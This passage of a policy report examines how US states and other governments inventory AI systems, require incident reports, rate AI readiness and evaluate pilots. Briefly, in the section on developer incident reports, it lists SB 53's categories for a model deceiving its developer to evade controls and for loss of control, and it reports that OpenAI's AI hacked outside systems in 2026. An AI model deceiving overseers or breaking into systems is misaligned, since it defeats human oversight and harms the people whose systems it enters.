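Oregon's yearly report on bias is only a recommendation, but a statute can require agencies to keep and publish records. A state whose strategy contains no safety measure may therefore still count failures under a separate law. Several US states require their agencies to list the AI systems they use, and newer laws require AI companies to report dangerous failures.

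### What the inventories record

Since 2023, Connecticut has required an inventory that gives four items for each system (Connecticut General Assembly, 2023): its name and vendor; its capabilities and uses; whether it makes, informs or materially supports decisions; and whether it had an impact assessment before launch. The list published by the Connecticut Department of Administrative Services has 28 systems, including Grammarly and software that scores pupils' written answers.

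All 28 have a "Yes" for the impact assessment. This is expected because Connecticut General Statutes' *State agency use of artificial intelligence. Policies and procedures* has barred agencies since February 2024 from introducing an AI system without one. The column shows that agencies say they followed the rule, but not what the assessors found. The assessments concern unlawful discrimination, not accuracy.

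The decision column is harder to believe. Only CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity product, has a "Yes". A tool that looks for fraud in claims and the engine that scores pupils' answers both have a "No", although the act covers any system that informs a decision. Officials may have marked the engine "No" because teachers can override its scores.

Vermont goes further on testing. Vermont Statutes' *Automated decision system; State procurement; inventory* requires officials to record, for each system, whether anyone independent has checked it for bias and whether it has any known bias. They must also record its costs and any savings, but the statute doesn't require them to record its error rate. Vermont Statutes then require the state's AI division to review the list for systems that affect residents' legal rights.

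At least ten of the 26 systems in the Vermont Agency of Digital Services' *2026 Annual Report* (2026) have "Not tested" in the testing field. Some, such as mapping software, pose little risk of bias. But one is GenTax, which scores tax returns for fraud risk and holds suspicious ones for later processing. The agency describes the effect on residents as indirect, though taxpayers whose returns GenTax holds might consider it direct.

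One entry, for a tool that extracts data from documents, does mention reduced reliability with handwriting and poor scans, but it gives no number. The remark is in the bias field because the inventory has no better place for it, and it appears only because someone knew of the weakness. Elsewhere, the same report gives 99.95% availability for core systems and credits its ChatVT assistant with resolving 15% of incidents without a person, but the inventory's entry for ChatVT has no figure for wrong answers.

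New York State Technology Law's *Artificial intelligence (AI) inventory* requires only that the list include each system's purpose and uses, and lets the state's Office of Information Technology Services choose the other items. New York State Technology Law's *Automated decision-making tool inventory* sets the same minimum for a second inventory, which covers automated decision-making tools. New York State's *NYS AI Systems Inventory* (2025) lists the agency, vendor, product, main AI capability and a description, but has no fields for tests, errors or complaints.

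The first edition of New York's AI inventory, published in December 2025, lists 19 programs from 13 of about 100 agencies. New York Focus' *New York is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026) found well-known systems missing, including the facial recognition that the motor vehicles department has used against fraud since 2010. The technology office did not independently check the entries, and its director guessed that the list was smaller than it should be. State auditors had predicted gaps in the inventory.

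Lawsuits would be easy to add to the list. Three of the listed programs have led to litigation. One is Eightfold, a hiring platform that the Labor Department uses to match people with jobs and that faces a suit over its screening practices. The suits may be unrelated to New York's use of the products, but they are a reason to check. In June 2026 the technology office dropped a rule requiring certain agencies, including the Labor Department, to assess AI risks jointly with it. Agencies now assess these risks largely on their own.

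Washington State's inventory, required by a governor's directive rather than a statute, shows how much a total depends on the question asked. In 2022 WaTech gave agencies a definition of an automated decision system and asked whether each of their applications met it. The agencies identified 31 out of 6,125. In 2023 WaTech asked two simpler questions, whether an application used personal information and whether it made decisions that affect people, and counted every application for which both answers were yes. WaTech's *Automated Decision Systems Inventory* (2023) reports a new total of 129 out of 8,379. The health department had seven systems on the first list and five on the second, with none in common. Most of the rise probably came from the new wording.

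Washington's newer rules come closest to requiring a reliability measure. WaTech's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025) requires agencies to monitor AI outputs for accuracy, with controls that depend on the level of risk. For high-risk generative systems, agencies must check outputs at least once a year and should collect data on effectiveness, fairness and reliability. But the policy does not require them to report incidents or publish the results, so agencies may soon have error rates that nobody outside them sees.

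| State | What the record shows about testing | Error rates or incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | Whether an impact assessment took place | None |
| Vermont | Whether anyone independent tested for bias | None |
| New York | Nothing | None |
| Washington | Nothing in the 2023 list; agencies now monitor accuracy themselves | None |
| California | Accuracy checks and audits, described in words | None |

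### California's empty inventory

A 2023 California law, Assembly Bill 302, requires a yearly inventory of high-risk automated decision systems. These systems take the place of a person's judgement, or help a person to reach one, where the result has legal or comparably serious consequences. The law's examples include housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. The law defines an automated decision system as one that produces a simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation, and excludes spam filters, calculators and databases.

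For the first inventory, the California Department of Technology sent 204 agencies this definition of high risk and a form. According to its *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), 198 replied and none reported a high-risk system.

The corrections department was using an algorithm called COMPAS to score prisoners. The Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits, had used fraud scores from Thomson Reuters to pause payments to 1.1 million people over the Christmas and New Year holidays in 2020. CalMatters (2025) reported that about 600,000 of those claims later turned out to be legitimate. A reliability measure would include this kind of figure, but it came from a separate state analysis of a system that the inventory left out.

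Agencies could leave such systems out because each one interpreted the law for itself. Jonathan Porat, the technology department's chief technology officer, told CalMatters, "I only know what they report back up to us". The definition includes systems that assist a decision, but an agency that treats a score as one factor among several may have concluded that its staff made the decisions. Legislative staff seem to have taken a broader view. They had estimated that assessing the state's high-risk algorithms would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which would make little sense if the state had none.

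The state corrected itself in June 2026. The second inventory uses the same definition, and the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) lists six systems in use at three agencies:

- COMPAS, which helps to choose prisoners' rehabilitation programmes
- the California Static Risk Assessment, which predicts whether a person will face a felony arrest within three years of release
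- a parole tool that recommends sanctions and whether to end supervision
- Proctorio, which flags possible cheating in remote university exams
- Turnitin's detector of AI-written essays
- the Thomson Reuters fraud scores

It also lists a cannabis packaging checker still in development and an abandoned trial of AI to screen job applicants. Some of the six had been in use for years. According to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026), the technology department says it found more this time because it questioned agencies about their systems.

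The department says its staff interviewed the agencies that had reported a high-risk system, so an agency that had wrongly answered "none" may not have been interviewed. Six of the interviewed agencies then withdrew seven systems. The withdrawals look mostly sound, since they include a cybersecurity product and security cameras whose automated features were switched off. Agencies could also add a system after the deadline.

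Most agencies filled the new inventory's entry for accuracy metrics with prose instead of numbers. The employment department says that it tracks false positives but doesn't give the number. The cannabis regulator tested its tool on hundreds of images and found "very comparable results" to those of its inspectors. The university acknowledges that outside studies of Turnitin found false accusations, especially against students who are not native English speakers, but it reports no rate for its own campuses. The parole system already generates a report on how often agents override its recommendations. Publishing that percentage would take almost no effort and would provide a first reliability figure, although an agent can be wrong to override a recommendation.

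Such figures matter because a prisoner with the top score on the static risk assessment cannot join the state's community re-entry programmes. Corrections staff cannot change an automated score, so anyone who wants to appeal has to go to the county that supplied the criminal record.

The list also omits several generative AI projects, according to KPBS, including Poppy, an assistant for state employees that drafts documents and researches policy. In 2023, the governor ordered a separate inventory of high-risk generative AI, but the technology department refused to give CalMatters a copy, citing security.

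### Incident reports from AI developers

The stronger reporting duties fall on AI companies. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The public cannot request the reports, but the office must publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027, so California has no published count yet.

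The count may be very low. The statute recognises four kinds of critical incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises, meaning that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
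- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply when OpenAI's AI hacked outside systems in 2026. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls that a mistake. The law did not apply partly because a break-in that injures nobody usually doesn't meet its definition of a reportable incident.

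Governor Gavin Newsom responded in September 2026 by ordering new safety rules that revive parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The order also speeds up a system of independent safety audits. In November the state announced its next steps towards mandatory standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Audits could produce their own safety measures, but only the legislature can change which incidents SB 53 covers.

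New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Developers must report a critical incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, compared with 15 days in California. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which will publish a yearly report. Illinois also has a law with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

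The incident-reporting rule in Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or for deciding benefit claims, and not just to the makers of the largest models. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights. An unlawful refusal of benefits could therefore qualify even if nobody was physically hurt.

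| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to an authority if there is imminent danger | Anonymised yearly totals from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Yearly report |
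| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | No required count |

The American laws could still lose force. President Donald Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal a state statute, although StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) describes it as a ban on enforcing state AI laws. Congress could override the states, but a bill that would do so, the Great American AI Act, was still a discussion draft in mid-November 2026.

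### Duties on state agencies

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required anyone to report the failures of the hypothetical benefits chatbot, which cost 37 households a payment. The failures would not have been a critical incident that the developer of the underlying model had to report, and the social services department is not a developer. The inventory rules in Connecticut, Vermont, New York, Washington and California do not require agencies to report incidents either. A state can therefore require an AI company to file a report within 72 hours while its own benefits office has no duty to record that its software wrongly refused a claim.

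In November 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, which will focus on misconduct by technology companies, according to StateScoop. It will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and help enforce laws on chatbots' responses to suicidal users and on fake intimate images. The unit adds to the state's oversight capacity, and the number of investigations it opens would be a simple measure of that capacity. The technology office's director told legislators that, within government, the agency using a system is responsible for its risks. Many of the officials who direct AI in other states lack staff.

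Under Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must also report any serious incident it identifies, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities. Public bodies are not exempt, so a European benefits office would have a duty that its state counterpart in New York or California lacks. That duty may be delayed, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, many of them until December 2027.

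### Why incident counts mislead

The number of reported incidents depends on how safe the systems are, how much people use them, how often someone notices a failure, and how often that person reports it.

logged incidents = decisions made × incidents per decision × share of incidents logged

Reporting rules can greatly distort comparisons of incident counts, as a hypothetical example shows. States A and B each run 200 AI systems. State A requires its agencies to report incidents, and they log 40 in a year. State B has no such rule and logs two. By these counts, State A looks 20 times as dangerous as State B. It also seems to be getting worse, because it logged only three incidents in the year before the rule.

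Auditors then search a sample of case files in each state without looking at the logs. In State A they find 20 incidents, 16 of which are in the log. The log therefore seems to capture about 80% of incidents, so the true total would be about 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50. In State B they find 50 incidents, only one of which is in the log. That log seems to capture about 2% of incidents, so the true total would be about 2 ÷ 0.02 = 100.

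| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | 200 | 200 |
| Incidents logged | 40 | 2 |
| Incidents auditors found | 20 | 50 |
| Of those, already in the log | 16 | 1 |
| Estimated true total | 50 | 100 |
| Decisions made with AI | 10 million | 1 million |
| Incidents per million decisions | 5 | 100 |

State B has twice as many incidents, but its systems make only a tenth as many decisions, so each decision is 20 times as likely to go wrong. Comparing incidents per system gives the opposite ranking, which is misleading because it counts a rarely used translation tool the same as software that scores every tax return.

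The estimate for State B is uncertain because it depends on a single match. If the auditors had found two of their 50 incidents in the log, the estimated total would have been 50, the same as State A's, but State B's decisions would still have been ten times as likely to go wrong as State A's. Both totals are probably too low, because obvious failures are more likely to be logged and auditors are more likely to notice them, which makes the logs look more complete than they are.

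Incident totals also don't show severity unless states publish incidents by type of harm. For example, 30 of State A's 40 incidents might be wrong opening hours on a website, while State B's two might be wrongful arrests.

Changes in the questions officials ask have already shifted official counts. Washington's count of automated decision systems quadrupled when WaTech changed its questions, and California's count of high-risk systems went from zero to six largely because officials asked harder questions. A reader who took California's two inventories at face value would have concluded that the state began predicting reoffending and scoring benefit claims within a single year. Both states were counting systems, which are much easier to find than failures.

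The first yearly summary under SB 53 will have the same problem. A total of zero could mean that the models were safe, that developers failed to notice or report something, or that events such as the OpenAI hack fell outside the definition. Publishing the number of developers and models covered, along with reports of near misses below the threshold, would help readers tell these explanations apart. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California's choices in carrying out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere, so other governments may copy the summary's format.

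## Surveys of officials and outside ratings

Inventories and incident logs can lead to improvements only if someone reads them, and in most US states that job is new. In 2023 fewer than 20% of states had a chief AI officer or someone with a similar title. By November 2026 at least 46 states had someone directing AI, according to a survey of state AI officers by NASCIO, the association of state technology chiefs. StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026) gives the main results.

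### What state AI officers can do

Officials from 33 states and territories took part. Almost all (97%) said their state had AI policies or guidance, and 83% said it had a process for agencies to submit proposed uses of AI for review. While 72% had jurisdiction over every executive agency, only 44% could set statewide AI policy alone, and another 16% shared that power. Just over half could enforce compliance. In addition, 56% said their state had no dedicated AI budget, and 75% named insufficient staffing as one of their biggest challenges.

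These results cover the staff, budget and legal authority behind oversight, so an office that approves every proposal without reading it would count towards the 83%. StateScoop reports no figures for completed reviews, such as how many proposed uses the officers examined or turned down in a year. It also reports none for tests, incidents or error rates, though NASCIO may have asked about them.

The sample is small enough that the 44% who can set policy alone are 14 or 15 people, and one different answer would move the result by three percentage points. At least 13 states with somebody directing AI did not take part. If those officials were too busy to answer, the staff shortage is worse than the survey found. But officials also have a reason to report a shortage, since it may help them get a bigger budget. The figures on authority are more trustworthy because anyone could check them against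 the document that created the post.

Those documents are often weak, because most of the posts were created by a directive from the state's chief information officer (CIO), who runs its central technology office, rather than by a law or a governor's order. Three-quarters of the officers are the first to hold their job in its current form. NASCIO's *The 2025 State CIO Survey* (2025) puts CIOs' median time in office at just over two years, with 12 departures in 2024 and nine more in 2025 by the time of publication. A new CIO could redefine or eliminate the AI officer's job and drop any record of errors the officer had begun to keep.

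NASCIO's *Privacy Persevering* (2026) found that 31 states have a chief privacy officer or equivalent, and that many of these officers play a central role in governing AI. Most chief privacy officers lack dedicated funding, clear authority and enough staff, so a state that assigns AI governance to its privacy officer may still lack the resources to do it.

### What NASCIO asks technology chiefs

In the summer of 2025, 51 state and territory CIOs answered NASCIO's yearly survey. One question asked which measures their state had put in place for generative AI, with ten answers to choose from:

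- rules for responsible use, security and ethics (88%)
- an inventory of uses (84%)
- advisory committees and task forces (82%)
- policies on development and use (76%)
- a governance framework (65%)
- data governance, including bias and privacy (53%)
- contract terms for purchases (41%)
- disclosure rules for companies that supply software (41%)
- measures to make use transparent and accountable (41%)
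- the technology's impact on staff and their work (27%)

None of the ten answers is about testing a system's answers, monitoring it after launch or recording its failures. States had no option to select for these practices, so the survey cannot show how common they are. The least common answer, on impact, is the only one that clearly concerns what happens once people use the technology.

In the same survey, NASCIO asked a better question, about how states make sure that products from outside suppliers are accessible to people with disabilities. Most states used contract terms (92%), while 36% used feedback from employees, 22% carried out regular audits, and 6% did not monitor compliance at all. The answers make it possible to tell whether states only required accessibility in a contract or also checked that the supplier provided it, and they show that most states only required it. Regular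 audits of AI are probably even rarer, since only 41% of states had contract terms for generative AI.

Federal law may explain the difference. The US Department of Justice had issued an accessibility rule for government websites and apps, with a first deadline in April 2026, so states needed to know whether their products complied. No similar federal rule required state agencies to show that their chatbots gave correct answers.

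NASCIO does measure adoption in some detail. The share of CIOs who said their own staff used generative AI in daily work rose from 53% in 2024 to 82% in 2025. Ninety percent of states were running pilot projects, and 25% had dedicated funding. AI is also first in NASCIO's *State CIO Top Ten Priorities* for 2026. The short description of the topic there includes "use cases", "ethical use" and "overall adoption", but not testing or incidents.

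### Code for America's ratings

Officials describe their own states in these surveys. Code for America, an outside group, rated the 50 states and Washington, D.C., in April 2026 using executive orders, laws, agency reports and press coverage. An advisory council reviewed the method, and states could comment on drafts and correct them.

Each state gets one of four grades for each of four stages. Readiness means leadership, training and technical infrastructure. Piloting is the ability to run controlled trials. Implementation means agencies rely on AI in everyday work, and impact means the state measures the results and learns from them.

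| Stage | Early | Developing | Established | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness | 8 | 17 | 15 | 11 |
| Piloting | 10 | 18 | 19 | 4 |
| Implementation | 26 | 14 | 11 | 0 |
| Impact | 29 | 15 | 7 | 0 |

States get their lowest grades for impact, the stage where they would have to show results. Ohio is the starkest example, graded Advanced for piloting, Established for implementation and Early for impact. Code for America calls the general pattern "governance-heavy, measurement-light".

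For the impact stage, an Early state notices benefits such as saved time only informally and has no criteria for success. In a Developing state, agencies document figures such as cost savings, accuracy or user satisfaction, but practices vary by agency. An Established state requires regular reports on how each system performs against set criteria. An Advanced state monitors systems continuously and changes them when performance drops or bias appears.

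The criteria for an Established grade may include accuracy and error rates, fairness and risk reduction, and efficiency and financial return. Few of the strategies covered so far include reliability measures such as error rates. But none of these criteria is required, so a state can earn the grade without an error rate. Vermont is graded Established for impact, even though its own inventory lists its tax-fraud software as not tested for bias.

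Code for America found little public documentation of how states watch for "drift" (a decline in a model's performance as conditions change), when they retrain models, or how they respond to incidents. It says this often kept states at Established for implementation, the second-highest rating, instead of Advanced, the highest. Eleven states are rated Established for implementation, and some of them may not have published what happens when an AI system fails.

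Another weakness is that there is very little public data on the impact of AI projects. Where there was none, Code for America rated the state's capacity to evaluate impact instead. This probably explains why Connecticut, Kentucky, Louisiana and Mississippi each have a higher grade for impact than for implementation. Their impact grades may reflect reporting rules and review bodies, which a state can set up before it has many AI systems in use.

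### Thirty-six national governments

The gap between rules and checks is just as wide among national governments. The figures below come from the OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026*, which surveyed 36 member countries. Germany and the United States did not take part.

| What the government reports | Countries out of 36 |
|---|---|
| At least one form of safeguard for AI, including guidelines | 36 |
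| AI in use in at least one area of government | 35 |
| An oversight or advisory body for AI | 30 |
| Decisions to adopt AI draw on evidence of possible savings or efficiency | 18 |
| Required risk assessment before deployment | 14 |
| Internal review committee | 12 |
| Audits after deployment | 11 |
| Any measurement of the impact of an AI system | 10 |
| A channel for citizens' feedback or complaints | 8 |
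| Rules on accountability for errors or misuse of generative AI | 7 |

At least 21 of these governments were using AI without requiring a risk assessment first, and at least 24 were using it without auditing it afterwards. Of the 30 countries with an oversight or advisory body, 27 have one that writes guidelines or codes of conduct, while auditing and enforcement are less common.

Eighteen governments told the OECD that evidence of possible savings or efficiency informs their decisions to adopt AI, but only ten had formally forecast or measured the impact of any AI system. At least eight must therefore be relying on evidence they did not produce themselves, which may have come from suppliers or other countries. The OECD asks whether expectations and pressure are driving adoption more than demonstrated value.

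The row on complaints matters for reliability because a government without a channel for complaints about AI cannot count them, and complaints are often the easiest way to discover that a system is wrong. Iceland's chatbot, Askur, handles 90% of the messages that people send to the government's central portal. The OECD presents this as a success because it greatly reduces calls and emails, but does not report how many of the answers are right. For a South Korean system that drafts procurement documents, the OECD does report a figure close to a measure of reliability, 99.9% compliance with procurement rules, along with a 70% cut in preparation time.

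Most of these data cover 2023 and 2024, before many duties under the EU's AI Act applied, and several governments have tightened their rules since. Australia, for example, now requires agencies to complete an impact assessment for certain uses. The OECD warns that audits can create false confidence, so a rise from 11 countries with audits to 20 would be an improvement only if the auditors examined how the systems performed.

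The survey is only a rough guide to states and provinces because the OECD asked about central government. Canada counts as requiring risk assessments because federal departments must complete and publish one before they launch an automated decision system, but that requirement does not apply to the provinces.

### What earns a high rating

Readiness indices turn this kind of information into a score or a ranking, and politicians like to quote them. An index's components determine what a government has to do to move up.

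| Rating | What raises the score | Closest item to safety or reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Code for America, impact stage | Published savings, regular reports, monitoring, inventories | Accuracy and error rates, as one possible criterion |
| OECD's AI maturity score | A strategy, open consultation on it, oversight bodies, transparency about algorithms, wider use of AI | Oversight bodies and transparency |
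| OECD.AI Index | Progress on research, the AI ecosystem, the policy environment, skills and international cooperation | Policy environment |
| Rutgers index | Government policies, AI workforce, data, infrastructure | Policies on responsible use |

The AI maturity score in the OECD's digital government index includes how much a government uses AI. A ministry can therefore raise its country's score by using AI in a new area of its work, whether or not the system works well. France has every item in the score in place, but none of the indicators the OECD lists for France's national strategy concerns errors, so a country can get full marks without a strategy that tracks them.

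The OECD designed its separate OECD.AI Index to measure national AI capabilities and track how far governments have followed the OECD's five policy recommendations. All five are about what governments should invest in, build or agree on. A count of AI incidents would fit best under the recommendation on the policy environment, but the fit would be poor because a government can follow a recommendation fully and still run a system that fails.

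*The State AI Readiness Index* (2025), from Rutgers University, goes further in mixing government with the surrounding economy. It is meant to show how ready states are to use AI in public services, and its purpose includes support for safe and trustworthy governance. The preliminary results put about ten states in the high group. The reasons given for California and Massachusetts include Silicon Valley, MIT and Harvard. Having MIT nearby may help a state find advisers, but West Virginia, which is in the low group, cannot copy that advantage. It is also weak evidence of whether a state's unemployment office checks its fraud scores.

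Code for America found that states with an Established grade for impact frequently publish figures for cost savings, fraud recovered and staff hours saved, and it calls published return on investment "a strong indicator" of maturity. That is a reasonable view, because a state that publishes a savings figure has at least measured something, has given auditors a number to challenge, and probably has the data systems to measure other things. North Carolina, which Code for America singles out for its financial reporting, also has audit and monitoring processes.

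For some systems, a mistake looks like a saving. Suppose two states use software to stop suspicious benefit payments averaging $1,000 each.

| | State C | State D |
|---|---|---|
| Payments stopped | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Share that were legitimate | 30% | 50% |
| Savings the state reports | $10 million | $15 million |
| Fraud actually stopped | $7 million | $7.5 million |
| Money withheld from people entitled to it | $3 million | $7.5 million |

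State D reports 50% more savings, although its software is much less accurate and stops hardly any more fraud. Anyone who saw only the published return on investment would think State D was the more mature state. The gap would close if State D corrected its figure whenever it released a payment, except that payments withheld from people who never appeal would still count as savings. Such error rates are realistic, as California's paused unemployment claims showed. A savings figure for this kind of system means little unless the state also reports what share of the stopped payments were legitimate.

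### Policies counted as practice

The ratings and surveys share a deeper problem because written rules are much easier to observe than everyday practice. Although 84% of CIOs say their state has an inventory of generative AI, some may mean a partial list that only the technology office has seen. Code for America cites a GovTech count of at least 13 states that were creating inventories. It also names New York's inventory, which has large gaps, as one of four that show how an inventory can become the basis of oversight.

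Outside ratings only partly avoid the bias of self-report. States could correct Code for America's drafts, which must have removed some mistakes. But the corrections probably raised grades on balance, because a state has more reason to object to a grade that is too low than to one that is too high. Desk research, like the coding of strategies, also favours states that publish a lot.

Ratings of a state's AI readiness depend on the raters' judgement, and two of them disagree about South Carolina. In May 2025 the Rutgers researchers put the state in their low group, finding little or no AI policy there beyond general rules on privacy and cybersecurity. Code for America rated its readiness Established in both 2025 and 2026. The two teams define readiness differently, and Rutgers describes its results as preliminary, with the weights still under review and a good deal of state data missing.

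Code for America also found that states with better readiness tend to do better at the later stages, and that infrastructure is the strongest predictor of the impact grade. This may be true, since good data systems plausibly make measurement easier. But the same team graded all the stages, largely from the same public documents. States that publish a lot would tend to score well at every stage, which alone would produce a correlation.

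Ratings based on policies also tend to rise over time. Between 2025 and 2026, Code for America raised the readiness grades of 18 states and lowered none. Most of these states probably did improve, but grades based on executive orders, councils and training programmes will seldom fall, because governments rarely abolish such measures. The OECD did record a few declines in its maturity scores between 2023 and 2025. An error rate, however, can worsen from one year to the next without any change in policy, and officials most need to hear about this kind of change.

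NASCIO could fix part of this by adding one question to its annual survey, which reaches nearly every state. The question could ask how states make sure that the AI they buy is accurate, with the same answer choices NASCIO used for accessibility, including "regular audits" and "not monitored".

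## Pilot evaluations and audits of deployed systems

Checking AI for accuracy requires examining particular systems, which governments mostly do through pilots and audits. In a pilot, a limited group tries a tool before the state buys more of it. Auditors examine tools already in use. Code for America found that states measure pilots better than full deployments, but the published pilot results are mainly participants' opinions of the tool.

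### Pennsylvania's 95 minutes a day

Pennsylvania ran what it calls the country's first state pilot of generative AI, from March 2024 to March 2025. The state gave 175 employees in 14 agencies a business version of ChatGPT, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Lessons from Pennsylvania’s Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025). All were volunteers, and 48% had never used ChatGPT. They filled in a survey every two weeks for about eight weeks and another at the end. The research team also held weekly focus groups and interviewed some participants.

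The best-known result is that ChatGPT saved users an average of 95 minutes a day, but participants estimated this themselves in the exit survey, and nobody timed their work. They also estimated that they used the tool for 35 minutes a day, which implies they did in 35 minutes what would otherwise have taken 130, more than a quarter of a 7.5-hour day. That is plausible for someone who drafts text all day, but harder to believe as an average for a group in which 48% used ChatGPT only sporadically and 4% had stopped or never started.

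People who got little out of the tool are probably underrepresented too. Only 136 of the 175 participants gave feedback, and the state acknowledges that employees who gave up on ChatGPT may have ignored the surveys. If all 136 answered the exit survey and the other 39 saved no time, the average time saved falls to about 74 minutes.

StateScoop reported that Governor Josh Shapiro scaled the estimate of 95 minutes saved a day up to eight hours a week and 30 hours a month. In February 2026, Massachusetts announced it would offer ChatGPT to all 40,000 people in its executive branch, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If each of them saved 95 minutes a day, the state would gain the equivalent of about 8,400 full-time employees, and its backlogs should shrink noticeably.

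Accuracy is one of ten values in the governor's 2023 order on generative AI, but the pilot did not test it separately. Participants did describe errors. One asked about case law, got cases that did not exist, and wrote that on legal issues the answers were "almost never correct". Another noticed that ChatGPT had made up how many years of experience a lawyer needed for certain jobs. Participants most often named writing, brainstorming and summarising both as successes and as disappointments. Without a count of attempts, it is unclear whether ChatGPT often fails at these tasks or people simply try them most.

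Pennsylvania then expanded access to AI tools. The state announced that the pilot "demonstrated clear benefits", although according to the pilot's report, the volunteers' experiences are "not predictive for all Commonwealth employees".

### Colorado, Arizona and North Carolina

Colorado tested Google's Gemini for 90 days with 150 employees, who had to complete training and sign a promise to use it responsibly. InnovateUS, which supplied some of the training, reports in *Implementing responsible AI in government* that the state collected its data through regular surveys. In a write-up for NASCIO, the Colorado Governor's Office of Information Technology (2025) says that 73% of participants could focus more on higher-priority work, 75% felt more creative and 49% felt less stressed. It also reports "a 74% increase in task completion", which could mean that participants finished 74% more tasks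 or, like the other percentages, that 74% of them said they finished more.

Colorado's Gemini pilot set out to evaluate accuracy, according to Digital Government Hub's *Colorado Case Study*. But the technology office's evidence of accuracy is that 83% of participants thought their work had improved. The state had data on more than 2,000 uses of Gemini, and checking 100 of them would have given a rough error rate.

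In January 2025 Colorado approved Gemini for any agency that wanted it. By that autumn about 2,000 of roughly 31,000 eligible employees were using it, according to StateTech (2025). The state has also published results for 100 AI uses that did not involve Gemini, of which 11 had shown a meaningful return on investment, according to StateTech's *Colorado Continues to Blaze a Trail for States’ Use of AI* (2025). Some of the other 89 may have been too new to judge.

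A pilot that measures only time saved can miss other benefits. Colorado deliberately included employees with disabilities in its pilot, and one with impaired vision told the state that Gemini let her follow meetings where people talked, showed slides and posted messages at the same time.

Arizona's Gemini trial was larger and shorter, with 203 users in nine agencies over four weeks in September 2024. Arizona Department of Administration's *Arizona Pioneers Practical Uses for Generative AI* says the results "suggest" that employees "could potentially" gain 2.5 hours a week. This is a possible gain rather than a measured one, and less than a third of Pennsylvania's figure. In North Carolina, the state treasurer's office surveyed staff before and after a ChatGPT pilot. Staff put the time saved at 30 to 60 minutes a day or more, according to the NC Department of State Treasurer's *Lessons from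 NC Treasurer’s Office Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025). In both North Carolina and Pennsylvania, 85% of participants reported a positive experience, so satisfaction is a poor guide to how much time people think they save.

The differences could come from the tools, the jobs or the wording of the surveys, and self-reports cannot separate these causes. The US government's Office of Evaluation Sciences (2025) advises agencies that introduce AI tools to focus on "validating the benefits to users (e.g., time savings)". Pennsylvania could easily have done so, because its first 56 participants started in March 2024 and other volunteers had to wait until August. The state picked the first group by hand. If it had chosen that group at random and given both groups the same tasks in the spring, it could have compared their speed and mistakes.

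### Why minutes saved can mislead

Time saved on a draft is only part of the calculation:

net saving = drafting time saved − checking time − correcting time − time spent on errors that slip through

A hypothetical caseworker writes ten letters a day explaining benefit decisions. A letter takes 20 minutes without AI and eight minutes with it, but 15% of the AI drafts contain a mistake that the caseworker would not have made alone. Checking a draft against the rules takes five minutes and catches two-thirds of these mistakes, and correcting one takes 15 minutes. Colleagues spend 90 minutes on phone calls and repeat work for each mistake that reaches an applicant.

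| Minutes per day | Caseworker checks every draft | Caseworker checks none |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by faster drafting | 120 | 120 |
| Spent checking | −50 | 0 |
| Spent correcting | −15 | 0 |
| Net saving for the caseworker | 55 | 120 |
| Colleagues' time on missed mistakes | −45 | −135 |
| Net saving for the office | 10 | −15 |

In an exit survey, the caseworker who checks nothing would report saving more than twice as much time as the careful one, even though the office would lose 15 minutes a day overall. Without checks, the tool saves the office time only if fewer than about 13% of drafts contain an extra mistake, so the office cannot know whether the tool is worth having until it knows the error rate. The table also omits the time and money applicants may lose over a wrong letter.

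Pennsylvania's participants said they regularly edited ChatGPT's output, so their estimates of time saved may already account for their own checking. They could not include the time that colleagues or members of the public spent dealing with mistakes later. Estimates can also be too low, since employees who fear for their jobs have a reason to understate how much time a tool saves.

### Ontario's test of medical note-takers

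Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, tested AI scribes, which record a medical appointment and write the notes, to decide which suppliers to approve. It gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings. Medical professionals then compared the resulting notes with the conversations, so they did not have to rely on users' impressions.

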